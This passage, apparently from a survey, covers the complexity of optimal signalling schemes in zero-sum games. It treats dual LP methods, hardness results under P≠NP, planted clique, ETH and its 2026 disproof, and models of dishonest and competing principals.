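This means finding the linear function with the smallest value at the prior among those that are nowhere below val. The value of any of these functions at the prior is an upper bound on what a scheme can earn, as with the line 4p in the running example. Some scheme achieves the smallest of these bounds, so that bound equals cav val(λ).

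The dual has only M unknowns, the entries of w, but a constraint for every belief μ. To test whether a given w satisfies them all, the principal maximises val(μ) − w·μ over beliefs. If the maximum is positive, the belief that attains it violates its constraint, and the principal adds that belief to the list of candidate posteriors. Otherwise, w satisfies every constraint.

Here is the procedure for the running example at the even prior. It starts with only the beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1 on the list, where each belief is the probability of state 1:

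| Beliefs on the list | Cheapest prices (w₁, w₂) | Cost at p = 1/2 | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/2, 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1, at p = 1/4 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | (0, 4/3) | 2/3 | 2/3, at p = 3/4 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | None |

In the first row of the table, the violation at 3/4 is equally large, so the procedure could have added that belief first. Each value is the most a scheme can earn using only the beliefs on the list. With the second list, for example, the principal can earn 2/3 by splitting the belief 1/2 into 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3.

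We can also solve the dual by hand. The constraints at 1/4 and 3/4 are

w₁/4 + 3w₂/4 ≥ 1 and 3w₁/4 + w₂/4 ≥ 1.

Adding the two constraints gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2, so the objective at the even prior, (w₁ + w₂)/2, is at least 1. Setting w₁ = w₂ = 1 achieves this minimum and satisfies every other constraint because val never exceeds 1. No other solution is optimal, since raising one variable and lowering the other by the same amount would violate one of the two constraints. Both constraints hold with equality at w₁ = w₂ = 1, so the best scheme uses the posteriors 1/4 and 3/4.

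The test was easy here because we know the whole graph of val. With many states, val(μ) − w·μ can have many peaks, and a search that only moves uphill may stop at one that isn't the highest.

### From the test to a scheme, and back

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that a fast approximate version of the test is enough to find a good scheme. With precision ε, the test must return a belief where val(μ) ≥ w·μ − ε if val(μ) ≥ w·μ + ε for some belief. If val(μ) < w·μ − ε for every belief, it must report that there is no violation. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

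Given a polynomial-time test of this kind, the principal can find a scheme within 5ε of the best in polynomial time. The proof relies on the grid with N = M/ε, but the algorithm never lists the whole grid. It uses the ellipsoid method, which solves a linear program by repeatedly proposing a solution and checking for a constraint that it violates. The method proposes only polynomially many sets of prices. Whenever the test finds a violation, the algorithm moves to a nearby grid belief and records it. At the end, it solves the original linear program using only the recorded beliefs. The 5ε bound allows ε for the grid, 3ε for the imprecision of the test, and ε for stopping the search for the lowest cost slightly early.

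Their converse is more limited. It covers only tests that assign the same number η to every state, where the question is whether val reaches η at any belief. A scheme's payoff is an average of values of val, so the concave function opt has the same maximum as val. An algorithm for the signalling problem gives approximate values of opt, and every local maximum of a concave function is global, so the ellipsoid method can find a prior where opt is nearly maximal. The scheme for that prior must then include a posterior where val is about as high.

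Reducing the equal-price test to signalling may increase the error by a factor polynomial in M. An FPTAS for signalling therefore gives an FPTAS for the test, but a PTAS for signalling isn't known to give a PTAS for the test. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that a better argument would keep the error within a constant factor. They use the FPTAS implication to prove that signalling is hard.

### Games where a coarse grid is enough

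The dual test also led Bhaskar and colleagues to a PTAS for a class of games in which states, rows and columns may all be numerous. In these games, which they call extended security games, the payoff at row i and column j in state θ has the form

A^θ_ij = Ā_ij + b^θ_i + d^θ_j.

The state can add one amount that depends on the row and another that depends on the column, but it can't change how rows and columns interact. In addition, the column amounts must satisfy a Lipschitz condition. For any two beliefs μ and μ' and every column j,

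|Σ_θ (μ_θ − μ'_θ) d^θ_j| ≤ γ max_θ |μ_θ − μ'_θ|,

where γ is a constant. Many small changes in probability therefore can't add up to a large change in any column's expected amount. Ā and the row amounts can be anything.

For such a game, the test searches all beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of ε/γ. To see why this is enough, let μ be the belief that maximises val(μ) − w·μ, and fix the row player's optimal strategy at μ. The row amounts and the term w·μ are linear in the belief, and μ is an average of its grid neighbours, so at least one neighbour does as well as μ on these two terms combined. Each probability differs by at most ε/γ between μ and that neighbour, so the column amounts differ by at most ε. The neighbour therefore comes within ε of the maximum. The number of grid beliefs is roughly M^(γ/ε), polynomial in M for fixed γ and ε.

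The same reasoning works without the dual. If the principal splits each posterior of the best scheme into neighbouring grid points, the linear terms keep their expected value and the loss from the column terms is at most ε. A single linear program over this grid therefore finds a scheme within ε of the best, rather than 5ε.

Dughmi's network security game has this form, provided that the penalty counts twice when the defender protects a node that is both attacked and vulnerable. If the defender protects one node, γ equals the penalty ρ. With 100 nodes, ρ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the probabilities can be multiples of 1/5, which leaves about 92 million beliefs. Solving that many small games is feasible, whereas the general grid for 100 states has about 10^143 beliefs.

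These games generally lack noise stability, so Cheng and colleagues' conditions for a PTAS don't cover them. The algorithm is also consistent with Dughmi's hardness results. If the defender protects d nodes, γ becomes ρd, which Dughmi sets to k/150 for planted cliques of k nodes. For an error of 0.3, the algorithm would then have to search beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 45/k, and as k grows with the graph, the number of these beliefs grows faster than any polynomial.

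## Limits on approximation after 2014, and what the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Bhaskar and colleagues, and independently Rubinstein, showed that under certain assumptions about older problems, general algorithms can't do much better than the grid and sampling methods. In October 2026, AI models disproved one of those assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so the results that relied on it need a different justification.

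### An FPTAS is NP-hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Bhaskar and colleagues rule out an FPTAS by assuming only that P and NP differ, whereas Dughmi had assumed that planted cliques are hard to find. An FPTAS for finding schemes would give one for the equal-price test, which is to decide whether val reaches a given number at any belief, so they only have to show that this test is NP-hard.

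They start from the balanced biclique problem, which is NP-hard. The input is a bipartite graph, whose nodes form two sides with edges only between the sides, and a number r. The problem is to decide whether some r nodes on one side all have edges to the same r nodes on the other.

The graph becomes a network security game in which the defender protects one node. Suppose the graph contains such a biclique, with r nodes on each side. The vulnerable node is equally likely to be any node on the left, and the attacker picks a node on the right at random, so the attacked node is always adjacent to the vulnerable one. The defender protects one of these two nodes with probability at most 1/r, so the attacker earns at least 1 − ρ/r, where ρ is the penalty.

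For a graph with n nodes, the proof sets ρ = r/n^7, so a biclique yields at least 1 − 1/n^7. Conversely, suppose that val is at least 1 − 1/n^7 − 1/n^8 at some belief. The proof removes every node with probability below 1/n^3 from the belief and from the attacker's strategy. Each node left in the belief must have an edge to each node left in the strategy, because a single missing edge would make the attack fail with probability at least 1/n^6, putting val below the assumed bound. No node can have a probability much above 1/r, or the defender would protect it. So at least r nodes remain on each side, and they form a biclique.

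An FPTAS could detect differences this small in polynomial time, because 1/ε would still be polynomial in n, but the differences hardly matter in practice. With 20 nodes and r = 5, the test has to separate payoffs about 4 × 10^−11 apart. A principal who reveals the vulnerable node in this game comes within 4 × 10^−9 of the best payoff. The theorem leaves open how hard it is to achieve a fixed error.

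### Planted cliques and a fixed error

A quasi-polynomial algorithm already achieves any fixed error, so a proof that some fixed error is NP-hard to achieve would give quasi-polynomial algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody expects such a proof. Ruling out a PTAS therefore takes a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and Bhaskar and colleagues use the planted clique conjecture.

They had to abandon the security game, because its penalty must grow with the graph. The new game instead uses extra columns to make the players spread their probabilities over many nodes, an idea from a 2007 paper by Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi. The state is again a node θ of a graph with planted cliques, and the row player picks a node. The column player can choose from these columns:

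- An edge column pays the row player 1 if the chosen node shares an edge with θ, and 0 otherwise.
- N columns ignore the state. In each of them, about 3.75% of the rows, chosen at random, pay −18 and the rest pay 2.
- N further columns ignore the row. In each of them, about 3.75% of the states pay −18 and the rest pay 2.

Entries in the extra columns average 1.25. If the row player's strategy and the posterior are both spread evenly over many nodes, every extra column gives the row player more than 1, and the column player prefers the edge column. If the row player instead puts more than a tenth of the probability on a set of nodes no larger than a certain multiple of log n, some extra column gives −18 on that whole set, so the row player's payoff falls below 2 − 20 × 0.1 = 0. The same happens if the posterior is too concentrated.

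N must be large enough to include such a column for every small set. It is polynomial in n, but the exponent is in the hundreds of thousands, so nobody could write this game down even for a tiny graph.

The graph contains 5n/k planted cliques of k nodes each, which together cover about 99.3% of the nodes. A principal who announces the clique earns the row player at least 0.99.

If a scheme earns at least 0.97, announcements worth at least 0.82 must have a combined probability of at least 0.82, because no announcement can be worth more than 1. After each of these announcements, there is a set T of at least a constant multiple of log n nodes, each sharing an edge with θ with probability at least 0.8. The random edges of the original graph account for less than 0.57 of this, so planted edges must supply the rest. As in Dughmi's proof, the posteriors average to the prior, so these contributions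 must come from a fixed fraction of the cliques. Each of those cliques makes up a substantial part of some set T, and the algorithm can recover the whole clique from that part. Dughmi's recovery method needed sets of more than (log n)² nodes, and reducing this to a constant multiple of log n makes the new proof possible.

(Bhaskar and colleagues calculate that planted edges contribute at least 1/4 to the average payoff. Their definitions give only about 1/5, but the proof still works with a smaller fraction of the cliques.)

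A polynomial-time algorithm that closed the gap between 0.97 and 0.99 would therefore refute the planted clique conjecture, so the conjecture rules out a PTAS. After rescaling to payoffs between −1 and 1, the gap is only 0.002, so the theorem doesn't exclude a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of 0.01.

### Birthday repetition

Rubinstein reached a similar conclusion from 3-SAT. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the n variables satisfies every clause. Under ETH, this takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0.

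An unsatisfiable formula may still have an assignment that satisfies all clauses but one, which would be too small a difference to show up in a game's payoffs. Rubinstein therefore first applies the PCP theorem, which converts the formula into a list of constraints on pairs of variables that each have a fixed number of possible values. Some assignment satisfies every constraint if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction η of them. The conversion increases the length of the problem by only a polylogarithmic factor.

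The game would be far too large if each player chose a complete assignment. Rubinstein instead uses birthday repetition, a technique that Scott Aaronson, Russell Impagliazzo and Dana Moshkovitz named in 2014. He splits the n variables into about √n groups of about √n each, and each player chooses values for only one group. With 10,000 variables, there are 100 groups of 100. If each variable appears in three constraints, there are 15,000 constraints and only 4,950 pairs of groups, or about three constraints per pair. Two players who pick groups at random therefore have a good chance of picking groups that share a constraint, much as two people in a small crowd are likely to share a birthday.

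With two values per variable, a player can fill in a group in 2^100 ways, compared with 2^10,000 for the full list. In general the game has size N = 2^Θ(√n). Since (log N)² is then proportional to n,

N^(log N) = 2^((log N)²) = 2^Θ(n).

An algorithm much faster than N^(log N) would therefore solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allowed.

### Getting the assignment into the announcement

Rubinstein wants to force the principal to announce a satisfying assignment to all n variables, because only the choice of announcement can be hard to compute. But a game of size N can encode only about √n bits in each state.

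In Rubinstein's game, the state therefore contains one random group and random values for its variables. These values usually don't belong to any satisfying assignment. The principal picks the shift that turns them into the values of a particular satisfying assignment, and announces both the shift and the whole assignment encoded with it. Because nature's values are random, the announcement doesn't reveal which group nature drew.

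Two extra payoffs constrain the players' choices of shift and group. Each player earns 1 for naming the secret bit for the shift they use, and the principal reveals only the bit for the right shift. Each player also earns 1 for naming a collection of half the groups that includes the opponent's group, which forces both players to choose their groups almost evenly.

The rest of the row player's payoff is

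δ τ(row, nature) − δ² τ(column, nature) + δ³ τ(row, column),

where δ is a small positive constant. Each τ is 1 if the two sets of values satisfy every constraint on their groups, and 0 otherwise. Both players want to agree with nature, since those terms are the largest, and the last term rewards the row player if the two players also agree with each other.

If the formula is satisfiable, the announced assignment passes every check and gives the row player at least δ − δ² + δ³. If it isn't, the column player can choose values with the same probabilities as the row player. Their choices behave like a single random assignment, which must violate at least a fraction η of the constraints. Because two groups share at most a fixed number of constraints, the final check fails with at least a fixed probability κ. The row player therefore gets at most about δ − δ² + (1 − κ)δ³, whatever the principal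 announces.

The gap κδ³ is constant but small (below 0.001 at δ = 0.1). Under ETH, achieving some fixed error therefore takes time N^Ω̃(log N), where the tilde hides powers of log log N. This nearly matches the running time of the quasi-polynomial algorithm. Rubinstein considered ETH more believable than the planted clique conjecture because ETH concerns the hardest formulas, while the planted clique conjecture concerns typical random graphs.

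### Approximating by a factor

Rubinstein also considers schemes that earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best payoff. The construction is similar, but each player chooses a value for one variable instead of a whole group, so the game has only polynomial size. If each variable appears in d constraints, two random variables share a constraint with probability about d/n. This shrinks the payoff from the checks and the gap between the two cases by the same factor, so the gap remains a fixed fraction of the payoff. Finding such a scheme is therefore NP-hard for some fixed ε. The additive gap, of order 1/n, gives a second proof that an FPTAS is NP-hard.

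The multiplicative result needs both positive and negative payoffs, which can make multiplicative approximation hard merely because the best value is close to zero. If we subtract 0.99 from every entry of the running example, the best scheme at the even prior is worth 0.01, and a scheme that falls short by 0.01 earns nothing. Rubinstein points out that the proof doesn't rely on this effect, because the gap is also a fixed fraction of the average payments before gains and losses cancel. The result doesn't cover games in which the row player's payoffs are never negative.

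### The disproof of ETH

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved ETH false. As Lance Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, the model's algorithm handles k-SAT, the version with k terms per clause, for every fixed k. Apart from a polynomial factor, it runs in time

2^O(n log log n/√log n),

and it also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. An internal Claude research model had found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies formalised their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

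Simpler proofs soon appeared. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The exponent is smaller than any fixed multiple of n once n is large enough, which is enough to refute ETH. But the improvement grows very slowly. Even with 2^10,000 variables, the running-time formula divides the exponent by only about 7.5, ignoring the constant. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it gives no speedup on any formula that fits in a computer.

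Rubinstein's additive bound now rests on a false premise. The bound may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, a false premise doesn't make the conclusion false. The new algorithm also doesn't help a principal find schemes, because Rubinstein's reduction turns formulas into games, and a faster method for formulas doesn't yield one for games.

### What survives

The reduction does not depend on ETH, so a weaker assumption about 3-SAT can be used instead. The conclusions for signalling are inferences from the reduction, and neither Rubinstein nor the 2026 papers on replacing ETH state them.

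Let s be the number of variables plus the number of clauses in a 3-SAT formula. The PCP theorem lengthens the formula only by a power of log s, so the game has size N = 2^Õ(√s), where the tilde now hides powers of log s. A PTAS runs in time polynomial in N for each fixed error, so

a PTAS for public schemes would solve 3-SAT in time 2^Õ(√s).

A PTAS would imply an algorithm for 3-SAT that runs in 2^Õ(√s) time, far faster than the new algorithms. For s = 10^12, the exponent would be around 10^6 before logarithmic factors, while OpenAI's formula gives around 8 × 10^11 before its constant. If 3-SAT takes longer than 2^Õ(√s), there is still no PTAS.

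(Here the clauses have to count towards the size. Under ETH, researchers could assume that a formula had few clauses, because a procedure called sparsification can break any formula into such formulas. *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026) points out that this multiplies the running time by 2^(εn), which is harmless under ETH but too much for finer bounds.)

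*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. According to SH, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because they don't lower the exponent from L to L^(1−ε).

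Brunner and colleagues prove that SH can replace ETH in many lower bounds with only a small loss in the exponent. Their theorem also covers reductions that take up to 2^O(s^α) steps for a fixed α below 1. Rubinstein's reduction takes 2^Õ(√s) steps, so the theorem applies with any α between 1/2 and 1. If SH holds, no algorithm achieves Rubinstein's fixed error in time N^((log N)^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. This bound is only slightly weaker than the original.

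Other assumptions give other bounds:

| If 3-SAT takes at least | Then a fixed error takes at least about |
|---|---|
| 2^(cs) for some c > 0 (ETH, now disproved) | N^Ω̃(log N) |
| 2^(s/(log s)^c) for some c > 0 | N^Ω̃(log N) |
| 2^(s^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0 (SH) | N^((log N)^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0 |
| 2^(s^0.75) | N^√(log N) |
| 2^(√s) | No bound beyond polynomial time |

The second row recovers Rubinstein's full bound, because the tilde already hides the lost logarithmic factors. Brunner and colleagues note that the new algorithms rule out assumptions of this kind for c below 1/2 but leave them open for c of 1/2 or more.

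Bill Gasarch's more cautious suggestion on Computational Complexity is to replace ETH with the assumption that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). This assumption rules out a PTAS for public schemes only if c is above 1/2 and n counts clauses as well as variables.

Researchers have already repaired some related results. Pasin Manurangsi's *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016), which concerns finding k nodes with as many edges among them as possible, originally assumed ETH. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Manurangsi posted a new version based on an assumption that Brunner and colleagues prove equivalent to SH.

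SH could fail too. People believed both hypotheses for much the same reason: nobody had found a faster algorithm. But a much weaker assumption than SH is enough to rule out a PTAS. The argument fails only if someone reduces the exponent for 3-SAT to about √s, and the 2026 algorithms are far from that.

### Choosing the best prior

Bhaskar and colleagues also used ETH to study a principal who can choose the prior as well as the scheme. Since cav val and val have the same maximum, the principal only needs to find a belief at which val is highest, such as 1/4 or 3/4 in the running example.

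Their proof starts from an ordinary two-player game, not necessarily zero-sum, in which the task is to find an equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the new game, the states are the second player's actions, so a belief μ takes the place of that player's mixed strategy. The row player chooses a mixed strategy x for the first player. The column player acts as an auditor, naming one alternative action for each of the original players. With suitable payoffs,

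val(μ) = max over x of [W(x, μ) − G(x, μ)/ε],

where W is the original players' total payoff and G is the total they could gain by each switching to their best reply.

In one prisoners' dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. Joint cooperation has a total payoff of 1.2, but each player could gain 0.2 by defecting. With ε = 0.1, the auditor's charge is 0.4/0.1 = 4, which leaves −2.8. Joint defection has a total payoff of 0.4 and no charge. A belief with a high val thus leads to an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff.

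Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved in 2015 that, under ETH, finding such an equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time for some fixed error. Bhaskar and colleagues' reduction gave the same bound for the best prior, which implied that Cheng and colleagues' sampling method was close to the best possible for Lipschitz functions without noise stability.

The disproof of ETH also removes the assumption behind these bounds. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein's proof also uses birthday repetition, so the same repair should work and show that a PTAS for the best prior would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^(1/2+o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to zero as s grows. SH would then rule out a PTAS and restore nearly the whole bound. This is also an inference, not a published theorem.

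### When the principal cares about strategies

The results so far assume that the principal cares only about the row player's payoff. If the principal instead cares about which actions the players take, even a PTAS is NP-hard. Bhaskar and colleagues prove this by reduction from the problem of deciding whether a graph with n nodes has a vertex cover of n/2 nodes, meaning a set of nodes that touches every edge.

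The states are again the nodes, all equally likely, and the row player picks a node. The column player can name a node, name an edge or play safe. Playing safe earns the column player 1. Naming a node earns n/(n − 2) if the node is neither the state nor the row player's node. Naming an edge earns the same amount if the edge doesn't touch the state. Otherwise the column player gets 0. The principal gets 1 if the column player plays safe and 0 otherwise.

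In a path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, nodes 2 and 3 form a cover, and a successful guess earns 4/2 = 2. If the principal announces that the state is 2 or 3, the row player can pick 1 or 4 at random. Each node then has probability 1/2 of being the state or the row player's choice, so naming it earns 1 on average. The edges 1–2 and 3–4 also earn 1, and 2–3 earns nothing. No option beats playing safe, so in some equilibrium the column player plays safe. The principal makes this announcement half the time and therefore earns at least 1/2.

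If the graph has no cover of n/2 nodes, the column player never plays safe in any equilibrium after any announcement, and the principal gets 0. A PTAS could distinguish 0 from 1/2, so it would decide whether the cover exists.

This result requires the players to reach an exact equilibrium. At the right belief, the column player is indifferent between playing safe and guessing, and a slight change can reduce the principal's payoff from 1 to 0. If the players need only reach an approximate equilibrium, Cheng and colleagues' quasi-polynomial algorithm applies, so NP-hardness is again unlikely.

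The table gives the status of each assumption in December 2026. "Open" means that nobody has proved or refuted it.

| What the assumption rules out | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An FPTAS for the best public scheme | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Coming within a certain fixed factor of the best payoff, when payoffs have both signs | P ≠ NP | Open |
| A PTAS when the principal cares about strategies | P ≠ NP | Open |
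| A PTAS for the best public scheme | Planted clique conjecture | Open |
| A fixed error in less than N^Ω̃(log N) time | ETH | False |
| A nearly best prior in less than quasi-polynomial time | ETH | False |
| A PTAS for the best scheme or the best prior (inferred) | SH | Open |
| A fixed error in less than N^Ω̃(log N) time (inferred) | 3-SAT takes at least 2^(s/(log s)^c) for some c | Open for c ≥ 1/2 |

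## Principals who lie and principals who oppose each other

The results so far assume a single principal who follows the published scheme. A principal who secretly breaks it can earn the row player much more than any honest scheme could. A second principal, working for the column player, can eliminate the gain from an honest scheme.

### A published scheme and a secret one

Rubinstein models a dishonest principal with two schemes, φ_alleged and φ_real. The principal publishes the alleged scheme, observes the state θ and then draws the announcement σ from the real one, using only announcements that the alleged scheme can produce. Neither player suspects a lie, so both update as if σ came from the alleged scheme and play an equilibrium of the averaged matrix at the resulting posterior μ^σ. The true matrix A^θ still determines the payoff. In Rubinstein's example, a mechanic promises to report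 any problem found in a one-hour inspection of a used car, but secretly favours the seller and always reports that the car is in excellent condition.

In the running example with an even prior, suppose the principal publishes a full-disclosure scheme but always names the wrong state. In state 1 the players hear "2", so the column player chooses Left, which would lose nothing in state 2 but loses 4 in state 1. In state 2 they hear "1", so the column player chooses Middle and again loses 4. The row player's choice doesn't matter, because both rows give the same payoff in these two columns. The row player gets 4 in either state, compared with 1 under the best honest scheme (cav val) and 2 with private knowledge of the state (V_row). No entry in the game is above 4, so no other lie could give the row player more.

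The column player could have held the expected loss to 2, whatever the row player knew, by ignoring the announcements and tossing a coin between Left and Middle. In every game, the column player has a strategy that ignores the announcements and guarantees an expected loss of at most V_row. So if a lie earns the row player more than V_row, the column player would have done better to use that strategy.

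### Why beliefs no longer have to average to the prior

Let x^σ and y^σ be the strategies that the players use after hearing σ. The row player's expected payoff is

Σ_θ λ_θ Σ_σ φ_real(θ)_σ (x^σ)^T A^θ y^σ.

If the scheme is honest, the states have probabilities μ^σ given an announcement σ, and the sum simplifies to the average of val(μ^σ). But a dishonest scheme can give the players a wrong belief after σ, so val no longer gives the payoff.

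The posteriors still average to the prior when weighted by the probabilities the principal claims, but the players hear the announcements with the real probabilities. With a prior of 0.1 in the running example, an honest principal can raise the players' belief to 3/4 or more at most 13% of the time. A liar can publish a scheme in which an announcement produces this belief once in a thousand times, and then make that announcement every time.

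In fact, the prior hardly restricts a liar at all, provided it gives every state positive probability. The principal can choose any finite list of beliefs, give each a tiny alleged probability, and add one more belief that brings the average back to the prior. In each state, the principal then makes whichever announcement leads to the highest payoff there. If we fix the equilibrium that the players reach at each belief, the most that lying can earn is therefore

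Σ_θ λ_θ L_θ, where L_θ is the highest payoff in state θ over all beliefs the players might hold.

(If no belief attains the highest payoff, the principal can get arbitrarily close to it.) This formula is linear in the prior and involves no concave envelope. In the running example, L_θ is 4 in both states, so lying earns 4 at every prior except 0 and 1.

### Finding the best lie

The formula is simple, but finding the belief that achieves L_θ may be very hard. Rubinstein proves that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, finding a pair of schemes within 1 − 2^(−n) of the best is NP-hard. Any pair of schemes is within 1 of the best, so the theorem rules out nearly every useful guarantee. For n = 20, even a guarantee of being within 0.999999 of the best would be stronger than the one the theorem shows to be NP-hard.

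The proof reuses the games that Rubinstein built from logic formulas to show that multiplicative approximation is hard. With probability 2^(−n), nature draws one of these games with the players' roles reversed. The column player now benefits if the formula is satisfiable, and also has an extra, safe column. If the formula is satisfiable, some scheme lets the column player expect at least c₁/n from the other columns after every announcement. If it isn't, the column player can expect at most c₂/n from them after any announcement, where c₂ is smaller than c₁. The safe column's payoff is halfway between c₁/n and c₂/n.

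The rest of the time, the players are in a trivial game. The row player gets 0 if the column player picks the safe column and 1 otherwise.

If the formula is satisfiable, the principal publishes a scheme that announces the trivial game whenever it occurs and otherwise makes the helpful announcements, but actually makes one of the helpful announcements every time. The column player thinks the rare game has come up and leaves the safe column, so the row player almost always gets 1. If the formula isn't satisfiable, no announcement can persuade the column player to leave the safe column, and the row player gets almost nothing.

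The difference between c₁/n and c₂/n would hardly matter to an honest principal, because val changes only slightly when payoffs or beliefs do. Here the difference determines which column the column player picks, and in the trivial game that choice is worth 1. The quasi-polynomial method for honest schemes relies on small errors in beliefs having small effects, so it doesn't apply here. The theorem assumes only that P ≠ NP, not the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

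### Would the players keep believing?

Rubinstein lists several weaknesses of the model, starting with the assumption that the players believe a dishonest principal. If the game were repeated indefinitely, one would expect them to stop believing the principal. In the running example, a single payment exposes the lie, because a column player who expected to pay 0 has to pay 4. The principal also needs a private reason to favour the row player, who doesn't know about the lie either.

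Another weakness is that equilibrium selection matters again. All equilibria at a given belief have the same expected payoff if that belief is correct, but not if it is wrong. Suppose the principal publishes the three-in-four announcement for the running example. After "high", the row player chooses Top, and any mixture of Middle and Right is an equilibrium reply. After "low", the same holds with Bottom and with Left in place of Middle. An honest principal earns the row player 1 in every case, but a liar's result depends on the mixture:

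| Column player's reply to "high" | Liar's best policy | Row player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always Right | Always name the true state | 2 |
| Fair coin between Middle and Right | Any | 1 |
| Always Middle | Always name the wrong state | 4 |

(The reply to "low" is the mirror image.) In the first row, the principal's lie consists of being more accurate than promised.

Players may also be able to check part of what the principal does. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) outlines credible persuasion for a single receiver, who sees how often each announcement occurs but not the scheme behind it. A scheme is credible if the sender can't gain by switching to another scheme with the same frequencies. In the running example with an even prior, full disclosure isn't credible, because the principal could name the wrong state every time and still make each announcement half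 the time. With a prior of 0.1, the players would notice this lie, because they would hear "1" nine times in ten instead of one time in ten. At the even prior, the three-in-four announcement is credible only if the column player replies with the fair coin, since any other mixture gives the principal a reason to cheat.

A more suspicious player would ignore the published scheme and guess the real one. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) calls this covert signalling. In equilibrium, the receiver's guess must match what the sender does, so the sender can't systematically fool the receiver. Rubinstein's model doesn't require this match, and the large gains from lying depend on that.

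### Two principals who know the same state

Now suppose both principals are honest, but each works for a different player. They choose their schemes at the same time, and both players hear both announcements. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies this kind of rivalry. Its senders have opposed aims and run experiments whose results are independent given the state. Each sender's payoff depends only on the final public belief, so the model allows any number of listeners.

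With two states, they prove that every equilibrium reveals the state if and only if the senders' payoffs are not linear in the belief. This condition is very weak, since linear payoffs would make both senders indifferent to all information. The theorem also assumes that the payoff functions consist of finitely many smooth pieces, as val does in any finite matrix game with two states.

The running example meets the condition because its val function is M-shaped. The row player's principal alone could secure 1, but with a rival the players always learn the state and the value falls back to 0. To see why, suppose the column player's principal leaves some doubt. If the remaining belief is not 1/2, the row player already gains from it; for example, val(0.9) is 0.4. If it is 1/2, the row player's principal can move it with an announcement of their own. For example, if the rival reveals the state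 half the time and otherwise says nothing, the row player's principal can secure 1/2 with the three-in-four announcement. They risk nothing by trying, since val is never negative. The column player's principal can therefore hold the payoff to 0 only by revealing everything. Without a rival, saying nothing would also keep the payoff at 0 at this prior.

When val takes both signs, Ravindran and Cui add a step to the proof. They first subtract from each payoff function the straight line joining its values at certainty about the state. This doesn't affect the senders' incentives, because disclosure can't change the average of a linear function. Both payoffs are now 0 when the state is known. Either sender can therefore guarantee 0 by revealing the state, so each gets exactly 0 in equilibrium.

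If the payoffs aren't linear, one sender usually gains at every belief close enough to certainty, say from r up to but not including 1. Suppose the rival leaves some doubt, and let y be the lowest belief above 0 that the rival's announcement would produce on its own. The first sender can sometimes make an announcement that would on its own produce a very high belief x, and otherwise reveal that the state is 2. With an even prior, the two announcements together produce the belief

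xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)).

If r = 3/4 and y = 0.1, then x = 27/28 is high enough to bring the combined belief up to r. After such an announcement, the first sender gains whenever the rival has left doubt and gets 0 whenever the rival has revealed the state. The expected payoff is then positive, which can't happen in equilibrium, so the rival must reveal everything. (If both payoffs are 0 near both ends, a similar argument uses the nearest beliefs where they aren't.)

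The same result applies to the prosecutor and the judge. If a defence lawyer can also commission investigations, the conviction rate falls from 60% to 30%, which is the share of defendants who are guilty.

### More states, and limits on what principals can do

With more than two states, the senders reveal the state in every equilibrium if and only if, for each pair of states, some sender's payoff is nonlinear across the beliefs that rule out all states but those two. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, lobbyists inform a politician about whether climate change is a low, medium or high threat. If she would pass the strong law in both the medium and the high case, the lobbyists may leave her unsure which of the two it is, but they still tell her everything that could affect her decision. In a matrix game, the principals could likewise leave the players unsure which of two states holds if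 both states have the same matrix. Since either principal can force full disclosure, the row player always gets the average of the values of the matrices A^θ.

This makes the outcome easy to compute. A lone principal may find it hard to compute the best split of the prior, but with two opposed principals it is an equilibrium for both to reveal the state, and one linear program per state gives the payoff. The opposed aims are important, because *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) finds that when senders have arbitrary aims, computing an equilibrium can be at least as hard as it is for ordinary two-player games, even with a fixed number of senders, states and actions.

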